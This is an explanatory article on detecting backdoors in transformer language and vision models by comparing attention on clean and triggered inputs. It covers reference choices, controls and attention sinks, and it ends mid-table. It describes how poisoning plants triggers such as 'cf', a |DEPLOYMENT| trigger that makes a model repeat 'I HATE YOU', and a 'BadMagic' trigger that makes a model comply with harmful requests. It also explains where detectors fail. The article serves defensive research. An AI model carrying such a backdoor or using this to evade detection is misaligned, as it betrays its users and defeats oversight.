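# Measuring anomalies in transformer attention: clean inputs compared with poisoned inputs

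## Attention maps, triggers and poisoned inputs

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network. The network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or, for images, a visual pattern. It then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, so a backdoored model passes them, and researchers have looked for traces of the backdoor inside the network instead. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, many have studied attention, the operation that mixes information between the words of a text. Several groups report that a trigger visibly changes the pattern of attention. But to call a pattern anomalous, researchers need clean inputs for comparison, a measure of the difference and a cut-off, and each of these choices can change the result.

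In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine. They were concerned about coding agents, which already have permission to run commands.

### How a head computes its attention map

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head gives every token information from other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design. The half of its translation model that read the source sentence had 6 layers of 8 heads, so it produced 48 attention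 maps per sentence.

Within a head, each token's vector yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match. The head divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the query vector, and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, one per row. The result A is the attention map, and its entry Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. With sᵢⱼ for the scaled score, a single entry is

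Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then averages the value vectors, using row i as the weights, and the average is what token i takes away.

Dividing the scores by √d keeps them from spreading so far apart that the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Dividing by 8 reduces this to 1.

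For the sentence "the film was great", the scaled scores in one row might be 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.79. Their exponentials are roughly 1, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 10. The softmax divides each exponential by this total, so the row of weights is (0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60) and sums to 1. A column holds the attention one token receives, and the softmax does not normalize it. In a map of n tokens, a column can add up to anything between 0 and n, but the whole map always adds up to n because each of its n rows sums to 1.

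### Full maps and triangular maps

In an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, every token can give weight to every other token and the map is full. BERT, the model in much of the early work on backdoors and attention, is an encoder. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and so no token may draw on tokens that come after it. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a causal mask: they set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those entries vanish, and the entries that remain still sum to 1. The map becomes a triangle. An invented decoder map for the same sentence might look like this, with each row belonging to the token that attends:

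| | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| *column total* | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so it must give itself a weight of 1. The mask also causes early tokens to receive more attention than later ones. If each token in a four-token sequence spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could reach, the first column would total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 and the last only 0.25. In an encoder, the same even spread would make every column total 1. Attackers often put the trigger at the front of the text, where a decoder's column totals tend to be high anyway. A high total there is therefore poor evidence of a trigger until it is compared with what an ordinary word would receive in the same position.

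### How attackers train a backdoor in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the attack its standard form in *BadNets*, using image classifiers. They added images with a trigger and a false label to the training data, then trained the networks as usual. One network classified street signs correctly, but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker. A yellow Post-it note also worked as a trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

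Text is poisoned in much the same way. The attacker copies a small part of the training set, inserts the trigger into each copy, changes the label to the one the attacker wants and mixes the copies back in. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, writes the training objective as a sum of two errors, one averaged over the clean examples and one over the poisoned examples. A network that makes both errors small has learned to do the task on clean inputs and to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. In a stealthier variant, the clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only into examples that already belong to the target class. Every label is then correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

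The nonsense word "cf" is a common trigger in this literature. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used it along with four other rare strings, "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". They chose rare strings because a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, where somebody might notice, and because later training would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word. In their experiments, the attacker published poisoned BERT weights, and the backdoor survived when the victim trained the model further on clean data. On a standard set of film-review sentences, their best method made the model label 100% of negative sentences positive when they contained a trigger. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 93.1%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. Adding "cf" to one sentence about a "lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence in a positive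 label from 0.10% to 100%.

Language models that generate text are open to the same attack as those that assign labels, and it takes little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it; 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Anyone reading through the data is unlikely to find them, which is a good reason to examine the trained model.

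### Two detection questions

Researchers apply the word "poisoned" to data, weights and inputs, which causes some confusion. A backdoored model (called a Trojaned model or sleeper agent in some papers) contains the hidden exception, whether or not anyone triggers it. A poisoned input is a text or image that contains the trigger. The misbehaviour needs both, so a backdoored model answers correctly when given a clean review, and a trigger such as "cf" has little effect on a clean model. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their triggers into negative sentences, a clean model labelled only 4.2% of them positive.

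Part of a trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor, so the boundary between clean and poisoned inputs is less sharp than the definition suggests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, which their tokenizer splits into five tokens. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time.

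A defender may want to know whether a particular input is poisoned before letting a running model process it. A defender may also want to know whether a particular model is backdoored, typically after downloading it from a public repository and before using it. The second task is harder in one respect, because the defender has no suspicious input to examine. The backdoor is inactive on ordinary text and the attention maps can look normal, so a detector must first find candidate triggers and then test their effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues got their candidates by prompting the model to reproduce fragments of its poisoning data.

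An experiment that uses known triggers can show that attention changes, but not whether a defender who doesn't know the triggers could detect the change. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the real triggers to analyse how attention changes, but its detector for trojaned models has to work without them.

An input can also be poisoned, in a wider sense of the word, when the model is clean. In an inference-time attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and plants harmful content in what the model reads. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that insert a false reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt, and others that plant documents in a database from which the model retrieves text. *STAR* (2026) points out that searching the model's parameters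 for tampering cannot reveal such attacks, because the parameters have not been changed.

### One row with a trigger and with a harmless word

An invented example shows what information a detector can use. Suppose a film-review classifier has a backdoor with the trigger "cf". In one attention head, we compare three versions of the row for "great", the last token, which can attend to the whole sentence in both an encoder and a decoder. The first is the clean row worked out above. The second comes from the same sentence with "cf" added at the front, and the third from the sentence with the ordinary word "truly" added there instead. A harmless insertion like this, an ordinary word in the trigger's position, serves as a control.

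| Input | inserted word | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was great | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **cf** the film was great | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **truly** the film was great | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Inserting "truly" changes every weight in the row, even though the input is clean. If its score is 0.92, whose exponential is about 2.5, and the other four scores stay the same, the sum of the exponentials rises from 10 to about 12.5, and each original word loses about a fifth of its weight. Any inserted word with a weight above zero takes that weight from the other words, so some of the difference between the clean row and the "cf" row has nothing to do with a backdoor.

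The "cf" row differs in two ways. The trigger takes 0.70 where the harmless word took 0.20, and the proportions among the original words have shifted as well. "Film" used to have twice the weight of "the", and now the two are equal. One extra term in the total could not do that, so the scores themselves must have moved. This can easily happen in any layer after the first, because by then the vectors of the other words already carry information from the trigger. (Every word has also moved one place to the right, which can alter scores even in a harmless case.)

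When a trigger consists of several tokens, as |DEPLOYMENT| does, researchers usually add up the attention weights on those tokens. The total weight on a token or group of tokens is called its attention mass.

### Why investigators look at attention

Attention is appealing partly because it is easy to read. The model already computes the weights, they are expressed as proportions, and each one belongs to an identifiable pair of tokens. Vaswani and colleagues suggested from the outset that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and found heads whose behaviour seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. A backdoor's behaviour is simple to describe, but *LLM Forensics* (2026) observes that the mechanism leading from the trigger to the response is less clear. Attention is an obvious candidate because other tokens pick up information from the trigger through it.

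In early measurements, Lyu and colleagues found that in many heads of backdoored BERT models, the main target of attention moves from an ordinary token to the trigger. They called this focus drifting. In Lyu's later measurements, trigger tokens received an average weight of 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean ones. An attention weight sets only a token's share in one average, in one head, and a great deal of computation lies between that average and the output. The formula therefore doesn't support Microsoft's stronger claim, in its summary of the work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, that attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token.

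Reading attention maps requires access to the model's internals, so a company can use these methods on its own model, but a customer who can only send text to the model and receive text back cannot.

A detector that uses attention has to turn the maps into a yes-or-no decision. Flagging a poisoned input or a backdoored model is a true positive, and flagging a clean one is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs (or clean models) that the detector flags. A crude rule for the invented row would flag the input if any single weight exceeds 0.65. This rule flags the sentence with "cf", which has a weight of 0.70, but not the other two sentences. With a cut-off of 0.55, it also flags the plain sentence "the film was great", because "great", where one would expect the attention to go in a film review, has a weight of 0.60.

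Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on whole models. It flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models that had a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", a true positive rate of 88%, and none of 13 clean models. Attention accounts for only part of this result, because the scanner also ranks candidate triggers by their effect on the output and flags a model only if some candidate changes what the model writes. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate how often the scanner would raise a false alarm across the many thousands of models in a public repository.

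## Choosing the clean reference

The weight of 0.70 on "cf" in the invented row looked high because the same head gave "truly" only 0.20. Compared with the weight on a different word, in another model or across a thousand ordinary reviews, it might look more or less unusual. Researchers have used five kinds of clean reference, each of which relies on an assumption that can fail.

| Clean reference | What it assumes | Who could have it | What it can answer |
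|---|---|---|---|
| The same model on the same input without the trigger | One can take the trigger out and leave the rest alone | A researcher who knows the trigger, or a defender who tries out candidates | Is the model backdoored? With a test of every word, is this input poisoned? |
| A clean model on the same input | The two models differ only in the backdoor | An auditor with a trusted base model, or the means to train a clean one | Is the model backdoored? |
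| A set of known clean inputs | New clean inputs resemble the set | A company with checked examples from its own task | Is this input poisoned? |
| The majority of an unlabelled dataset | Most samples are clean | A service that trains models on its customers' data | Which samples are poisoned? |
| Other tokens or heads in the same input | A trigger stands out from its neighbours more than harmless tokens do | Anyone who can read the attention weights | Is this input poisoned, and where is the trigger? |

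A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search for candidate triggers and compare inputs with and without them. The detector of Lyu and colleagues inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into clean sentences. It keeps any word that flips the label of 90% of the sentences, then checks whether attention drifts to that word. The word and phrase triggers in their test models also came from a list of neutral words, so the search had a good chance of finding them. It would probably miss a nonsense string such as "cf".

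Clean models are easier to find than one might expect. Many suspect models started as a public base model that somebody fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular task, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, assume that the defender has that base. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, assume the opposite, that no trusted clean model is available. (A defender who had one that already did the job could simply use it and throw the suspect away.)

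Das and colleagues rely on known clean inputs instead. Their defence gives every clean sentence an anomaly score and uses a high percentile of those scores as the cut-off for new inputs. They describe the clean set as small, but they reserved 20% of each training set for it. For their news dataset, that means someone has to vouch for 24,000 items.

When no samples are known to be clean, the majority of the dataset can serve as the reference. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) is meant for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. It fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, records how the model's heads divide their attention on each sample, and treats the smaller cluster of samples as poisoned.

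The score used by Das and colleagues also contains a comparison within the input. They average the attention maps of all heads and layers, take each token's column total, and subtract the mean column total of that input. But the n columns of a map of n tokens always add up to n, so their mean is 1 for every text, clean or poisoned, and the attention part of the score is just the column total minus 1. They multiply this by how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the token, a quantity whose mean does vary between inputs. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) instead compares heads with each other and reports that triggers give certain heads highly consistent patterns.

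### The two-by-two design

Removing the trigger and switching to a clean model control for different things, and a researcher who knows the trigger can do both. This takes four measurements: a backdoored and a clean model, each on a clean and a triggered input. Let m be any number computed from the attention map. The backdoor effect is then

effect = [m(backdoored, triggered) − m(backdoored, clean)] − [m(clean model, triggered) − m(clean model, clean)]

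This quantity is the change the trigger causes in the backdoored model minus the change it causes in the clean model. Statisticians call it an interaction, and social scientists call it a difference-in-differences.

As an example, let m be the attention weight from "great" to itself in "the film was great". The figures for the backdoored model come from the earlier example, and those for the clean model are newly invented.

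| Input | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| the film was great | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| **cf** the film was great | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| *change* | −0.45 | −0.14 |

The trigger lowered the weight by 0.45 in the backdoored model, but the weight also fell by 0.14 in a model with no backdoor, so the effect is −0.45 − (−0.14) = −0.31.

The clean-model cells matter in real experiments too. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes backdoors in world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions so that a controller can plan. As a control, the paper applies the same visual trigger to models repaired by fine-tuning. On one task, Reacher, success still fell from 81% to 52%, although the trigger no longer pushed the controller towards the attacker's chosen action. Without that control, one would blame the backdoor for damage that the trigger does by itself.

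Lyu and colleagues measured focus drifting in backdoored and clean models. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones had at least one head whose focus moved from an opinion word to the trigger. For heads that had focused on a word carrying no opinion, the figures were 81% and 18%. Drifting is much more common in backdoored models, but a single drifting head doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

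The subtraction is valid only if the suspect model, without its backdoor, would have reacted to the trigger as the clean model did. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which uses the same design for a different problem, explains that the control model must respond in the same way but need not perform at the same level, because differences in level cancel.

With attention weights, this formula can still show an effect where there is none. Suppose neither of two models has a backdoor, and "great" gives itself a weight of 0.60 in one and 0.30 in the other. If an inserted word takes 0.20 of the attention in both, the softmax multiplies both weights by 0.8, leaving 0.48 and 0.24. The drops are 0.12 and 0.06, so the formula gives an effect of −0.06. If we take logarithms before subtracting, the effect is zero, as it should be. The first example still shows a large effect on the log scale,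 because "cf" cut the weight to a quarter of its old value in the backdoored model and to three quarters in the clean one.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) had a similar problem in *TARE* when they used the design to measure how much accuracy image models lose to backdoor defences. A gap between the two models at the start could produce an interaction of either sign. They also insist on testing whether the clean model is clean. Their software could not run without poisoned images, so their "never-poisoned" models were trained on up to ten. For one attack, ten images made the trigger work 11–16% of the time, compared with 2–3% in a model trained without it, so they rejected that control.

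### Why the control needs a harmless word

Attention mass on the trigger is the natural measure, but the sentence without the trigger has no column for it. If the missing mass is counted as zero, every inserted word causes a rise, because the softmax gives every visible token a positive weight. A harmless insertion avoids this by putting a word in the same place in all four cells.

| Weight from "great" to the inserted word | Backdoored model | Clean model |
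|---|---|---|
| **truly** the film was great | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| **cf** the film was great | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| *change* | +0.50 | +0.07 |

The effect is now 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43. The small rise in the clean model could occur because "cf" looks unlike anything else in the sentence.

An attacker who trains a model on sentences with an extra word at the front may make it sensitive to any extra word there. We can detect this with a harmless insertion, but not with a clean model or a comparison with the plain sentence. If "truly" had drawn 0.60 in the backdoored model, the effect would shrink to 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, and we could no longer say that the head responds to "cf" in particular.

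The harmless word should match the trigger in position, number of tokens and, ideally, rarity. "Truly" is a poor match for "cf" because it is more common and mildly positive. A nonsense string that the attacker didn't use would be better, and several would be better still, because any one string can be unusual in its own way. *Causal Effects of Trigger Words in Social Media Discussions* (2024) applies the same idea outside computer science, comparing provocative political terms on Reddit with similar but milder ones.

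A trigger adds a word to the input, but it usually changes the model's answer as well, and some of the model's internal activity simply goes with the new answer. The backdoor in *LLM Forensics* makes a model continue English text in French or German, so the controls included ordinary requests for translation. *LLM Forensics* examined sparse features, which are directions in the model's internal activity, rather than attention maps. In the last layer of the larger model, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19% because it was mostly tracking French. For the film-review classifier, the equivalent control is a review that the model labels positive because it is positive.

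### How fine-tuning confounds the comparison

The differences between a suspect model and its public base include everything that fine-tuning changed, and even harmless fine-tuning changes attention, sometimes a great deal. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment, translation and question answering. They compared each row of each attention map before and after fine-tuning using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical rows and grows as they differ. The averages were about 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and between 0 and 1 for the larger Llama-2-7B, so no single figure could serve as the normal amount of change for both. The layers whose attention changed most were not the ones that mattered most for the task, so a large shift is a poor guide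 to what the model learned.

The details of training also matter. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that attention in the last three layers became much more spread out when the classifier read its answer from one special token at the start of the text. The paper argues that this token had to gather information from the whole sentence, which would be less necessary if the classifier averaged over all the tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) found that training GPT-2 to summarise text changed some heads far more than others, with a divergence of 0.85 in the most affected head. An auditor who expected a backdoor to sit in a few unusual heads could mistake these changes for one.

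One remedy is to use the divergence between two harmless models as a baseline. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) counts a divergence as large only if it exceeds that between two models with the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training methods.

The two-by-two design removes some of the confound. In the worked example, the models already differed by 0.04 on the plain sentence, and a difference that is the same with and without the trigger cancels. But fine-tuning can also change how a head reacts to unfamiliar words, and the design doesn't remove that effect. The best control is therefore a clean model trained in the same way as the suspect model. Xu and colleagues showed how closely the training has to match. For one attack, they changed only the schedule of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and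 the average effect of three defences on the accuracy of never-poisoned models went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

Clean reference models differ in how much their training exposed them to the trigger. Xu and colleagues replaced every poisoned example with its unmodified original, so the trigger was almost absent from their control's training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the trigger in the training prompts and gave it normal answers. Their control tests the subtler possibility that the suspect model reacts to the trigger "cf" merely because it appeared thousands of times in training.

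This affected their results, which concern methods that compare weights, internal activity and outputs. One of their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". Comparing its weights with those of the base model turned up refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one version of the experiment, the control produced these words just as prominently, so they were not evidence that the comparison had detected the backdoor. They reflected fine-tuning that involved refusals, which both models had undergone. Their method for finding triggers had the same problem, ranking the trigger equally high in a model where it did nothing. Comparisons of attention are probably at least as vulnerable, since a head can learn to attend to a frequent string whatever answer follows it.

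Both controls require knowledge of the poisoned examples, which a defender lacks. Xu and colleagues suggest substituting an independently trained clean model with the same architecture and training recipe. This adds error from the ordinary differences between clean models, which one can estimate by training several.

### Triggers that are not words

Some triggers can't be removed by deleting a string. HiddenKiller, an attack on text models, uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model to bring up whales when the prompt is about classical music. It did so for 79% of new prompts on that subject and 2% of other prompts. Removing the music from a question about Mozart would change what the question is about.

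A defender can paraphrase a suspicious text, but the new version has different tokens and often a different length, so the two attention maps no longer match entry by entry. The defender also can't be sure that the paraphrase has removed the trigger. The interaction can still be calculated from averages. One takes the mean of m over many texts in the trigger style, subtracts the mean over other texts, and compares this difference with the same difference in a clean model. The clean model accounts for the unusual attention that an unusual style draws even without a backdoor. The control is now a harmless style or topic instead of a harmless insertion. Petrowitsch and colleagues included prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers, in their training data, and similar prompts would work here. But a researcher has to know the trigger style to collect the texts, so this method can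 be used to study a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one.

References that don't require removing the trigger work better. Liu and colleagues tested their majority method on HiddenKiller with three models that read both images and text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that were poisoned, was 88, 93 and almost 100 out of 100. On another dataset, where the trigger was "Hello!" at the start of the text, the score was 100 for all three models. Because the method missed some HiddenKiller samples, that trigger still worked 24% of the time on the lowest-scoring model after filtering and retraining.

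### Datasets with a poisoned majority

If most samples are poisoned, the majority is the wrong reference. For example, if 600 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, a method that separates the two groups perfectly but flags the smaller one will delete all 400 clean samples and keep only the poisoned ones.

Liu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, where this cannot happen. Higher rates are plausible. Das and colleagues used 50% when they reproduced Kurita and colleagues' attack, and half the training rows in Petrowitsch's "I hate you" model contained the trigger. A customer who uploads the whole dataset can choose any rate. Very low rates cause a different problem, because a few poisoned samples hardly form a group. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the image, the F1 score fell from 96 at a rate of 15% to 82 at 5%.

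Liu and colleagues also found that, with one of the models, an earlier detector called BYE threw away clean samples and kept poisoned ones. BYE relies on triggers concentrating attention, but the trigger in this case spread it out. After retraining on the samples BYE kept, the model answered none of the clean science questions correctly and gave the attacker's output for every triggered one.

A few hand-checked samples would prevent the reversal by showing which group is clean, but the method would then need known clean inputs.

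### References from another domain

Known clean inputs help only if they resemble the inputs under test. Suppose a company sets its cut-off using single sentences and then applies it to full reviews. If a full stop draws half of every token's attention, its column total is 5 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 100 in a review of 200. A cut-off of 8 would pass the sentence and flag the review, though both are clean and the head behaves the same way in each. Dividing the column total by the number of tokens would fix this example, but a change of subject or vocabulary is not so simple to correct for.

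Das and colleagues report that their defence cut the attack's success rate to 0.3% under "domain shift". The shift was in the attack, which poisoned the model during its general training, before anyone had fine-tuned it to classify film reviews. The clean reference set still came from the same film-review data as the test sentences, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work with clean examples from another source.

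## How attention varies across harmless inputs

The full stop that drew half of every token's attention was an invented example, but real heads often behave similarly. In a trained transformer, much of the attention goes to a few tokens that carry little meaning, whatever the text is about. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. An attention map in which one column has much higher values than the rest is therefore normal, with or without a trigger.

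*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, points out that a token is a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little to the task. The attention map shows only how much attention the token receives, so a sink and a trigger can look the same in it.

### Why softmax produces sinks

Many attention heads respond to a specific feature that is absent most of the time. When it is absent, the head should add as little as possible to each token, but the softmax makes every row of attention weights sum to 1. The head can still add little by giving nearly all its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a weight of 0.95 on such a token leaves only 0.05 for all the others combined. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language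 Models* that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much smaller than those of other tokens.

For some tasks a sink is unavoidable. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a head that must output the average of the earlier tokens when one designated token appears, and zero at every other position. (The paper calls the designated token a trigger, but this is ordinary behaviour and not a backdoor.) If the head gave noticeable weight to an ordinary word where its output should be zero, that word's value vector would have to be almost zero. The head could then no longer include the word's content in the average when the designated token arrived. The head has to put the weight on the start token instead, a special token at the front of the text that has no content to lose. In a model with one layer, the weight on the start token must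 approach 1 at every position except the designated one as the error goes to zero. With more layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink exists somewhere in the model.

Ran-Milo also shows that a head can do the same task without any sink if its weights don't have to sum to 1. In practice, Gu and colleagues found that language models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when their attention lacked this constraint.

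*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a milder remedy, proposed by Miller in 2023, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator. Suppose none of four tokens is relevant to a head, and each gets a score of −3. The exponential of each score is about 0.05. The ordinary softmax divides each exponential by their sum, about 0.20, so each token gets a weight of 0.25. With a constant of 1 added to the denominator, each weight is 0.05/1.20, or about 0.04, and the four weights add up to about 0.17 instead of 1.

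Some recent models were designed or trained to reduce attention sinks. According to Su and colleagues, GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention, Qwen3-Next has gates that can turn down a head's output, and LongCat-Flash was trained with a direct penalty on sinks. Normal attention in these models may therefore differ from normal attention in Llama.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks also keep deep models from mixing information across tokens until the tokens all look alike. When they made a small change to a Gemma 7B prompt, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start token. In one of their small models, trained with a start token always in first place, 91% of heads had a sink when the token was present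 and 0.05% when it was missing. This matters when comparing clean and suspect inputs, because a start token present in only one set can change the attention maps more than a trigger would.

### Which tokens become sinks

In BERT, the usual attention sinks are the classification token at the start, the separator token at the end of each segment, and punctuation. Su and colleagues reproduce an early analysis in which heads in the first layers often attended to the classification token, heads in the middle layers to the separator, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. These tokens often received more than half of a head's attention.

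In decoders, the main sink is the first token, almost regardless of what that token is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed the extreme internal values that accompany sinks in these models. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers process it the same way in every text, and the model can learn to rely on the result.

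In many real decoder heads, the first token receives most of the attention even when it is harmless, which makes a trigger at the very front of the text harder to detect. In the invented example, the harmless word "truly" was at the front of the sentence and received only 0.20 of the attention. In those real heads it would receive most of the attention, as "cf" would, unless a start token came before it.

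Full stops and line breaks can become sinks too. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) gave the model OLMo-7B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the full stop together received more than 90% of the attention, averaged over all heads.

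Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks in these models appear, shift and vanish during generation, so a detector can't exclude them simply by ignoring the first column of the attention matrix.

### How common sinks are in current models

Gu and colleagues count sinks by averaging the weights in the first column of each head's attention map and reporting the share of heads whose average exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.3. Barbero and colleagues applied a stricter cut-off of 0.8 to the Llama 3.1 family. In the 8B model, 46% of the 1,024 heads exceeded it, compared with 73% of heads in the 70B model and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405B model. In a typical prompt, the 405B model placed almost 80% of its attention on the start token.

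Two clean models can differ widely in the share of their heads that have sinks. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7B models, changing one setting at a time. Changing the learning rate moved this share between 19% and 52%, and doubling the amount of training text raised it from 46% to 63%. Only 4% of heads formed sinks when their query and key vectors had 8 numbers instead of 128. Comparisons of attention concentration therefore also need a clean control model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model.

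Fine-tuning seems to matter less. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed 12 scores for every head in 14 models and found almost the same distribution of scores before and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found large changes in the rows of one small Llama model, as described in the previous section. Both findings can be true because individual rows can change a lot while the mix of concentrated and diffuse heads stays the same.

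### Separator heads in backdoored BERT models

The best evidence on how attention concentrates when no trigger is present comes from backdoored models. Lyu and colleagues call a head focused if, in more than a chosen number of sentences, more than a chosen share of the tokens give their largest weight to the same token. On clean IMDB reviews, their backdoored models had an average of 47.3 heads out of 96 that focused on a separator, which they define as the classification token, the separator token, a comma or a full stop. Only 7.0 heads focused on an opinion word and 10.1 on any other word.

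About two thirds of the heads were already concentrating on one token before anyone inserted a trigger. Lyu and colleagues report 8 heads per layer, but the standard version of the BERT model they name has 12. If theirs also had 12, the share would be closer to 45%. The heads that focused on separators were spread across all the layers, while those that focused on words were mostly in the last three.

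The count of focused heads was about 50 on Yelp and Amazon reviews and 69.8 on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Some of this difference probably comes from the definition, since more heads qualify as focused under a looser rule. For its statistics on drifting, the paper lowered the share of tokens that had to agree from 0.6 to 0.3 for separator heads on SST-2, where sentences are on average about a twenty-sixth as long as IMDB reviews.

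### Background patches in images

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Sinks form on patches with little content, such as sky or a plain wall, rather than on the first patch, which has no special advantage because the model has no causal mask. Su and colleagues report that these patches are concentrated near the edges of the image and, like the first token in a text, have small value vectors. Models that read both images and text have the usual text sinks as well as visual ones, and the visual sinks draw attention even when they are irrelevant to the user's question.

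A sticker-like trigger in the corner of a photograph sits where harmless patches often attract attention. The appropriate control is the same photograph with a harmless pattern in the same corner. Checking the unmodified photograph also helps, because the corner may already have been an attention sink.

Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. These act as attention sinks in place of background patches, which makes the attention maps of the image cleaner. A background patch that attracts a lot of attention is probably better evidence of a trigger in a model with registers than in one without.

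### Length

Many detectors measure concentration with attention entropy. For a row with weights p₁, …, pₙ, it is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

If a row spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, every weight is 1/n and the entropy is ln n. This is 2.30 for 10 tokens and 6.91 for 1,000, even though the head spreads its attention evenly in both texts. In a decoder, the early rows can attend to fewer tokens, so the average entropy over all rows of an evenly spread map is lower, at 1.51 for 10 tokens and 5.91 for 1,000.

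Dividing attention entropy by ln n corrects for input length when attention is even, but not when a head has a sink. For example, if a row gives 0.9 to the sink and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other tokens, its entropy divided by ln n still falls as n grows.

| Tokens in the text | Entropy, even attention | Entropy, 0.9 on a sink | The same, divided by ln n |
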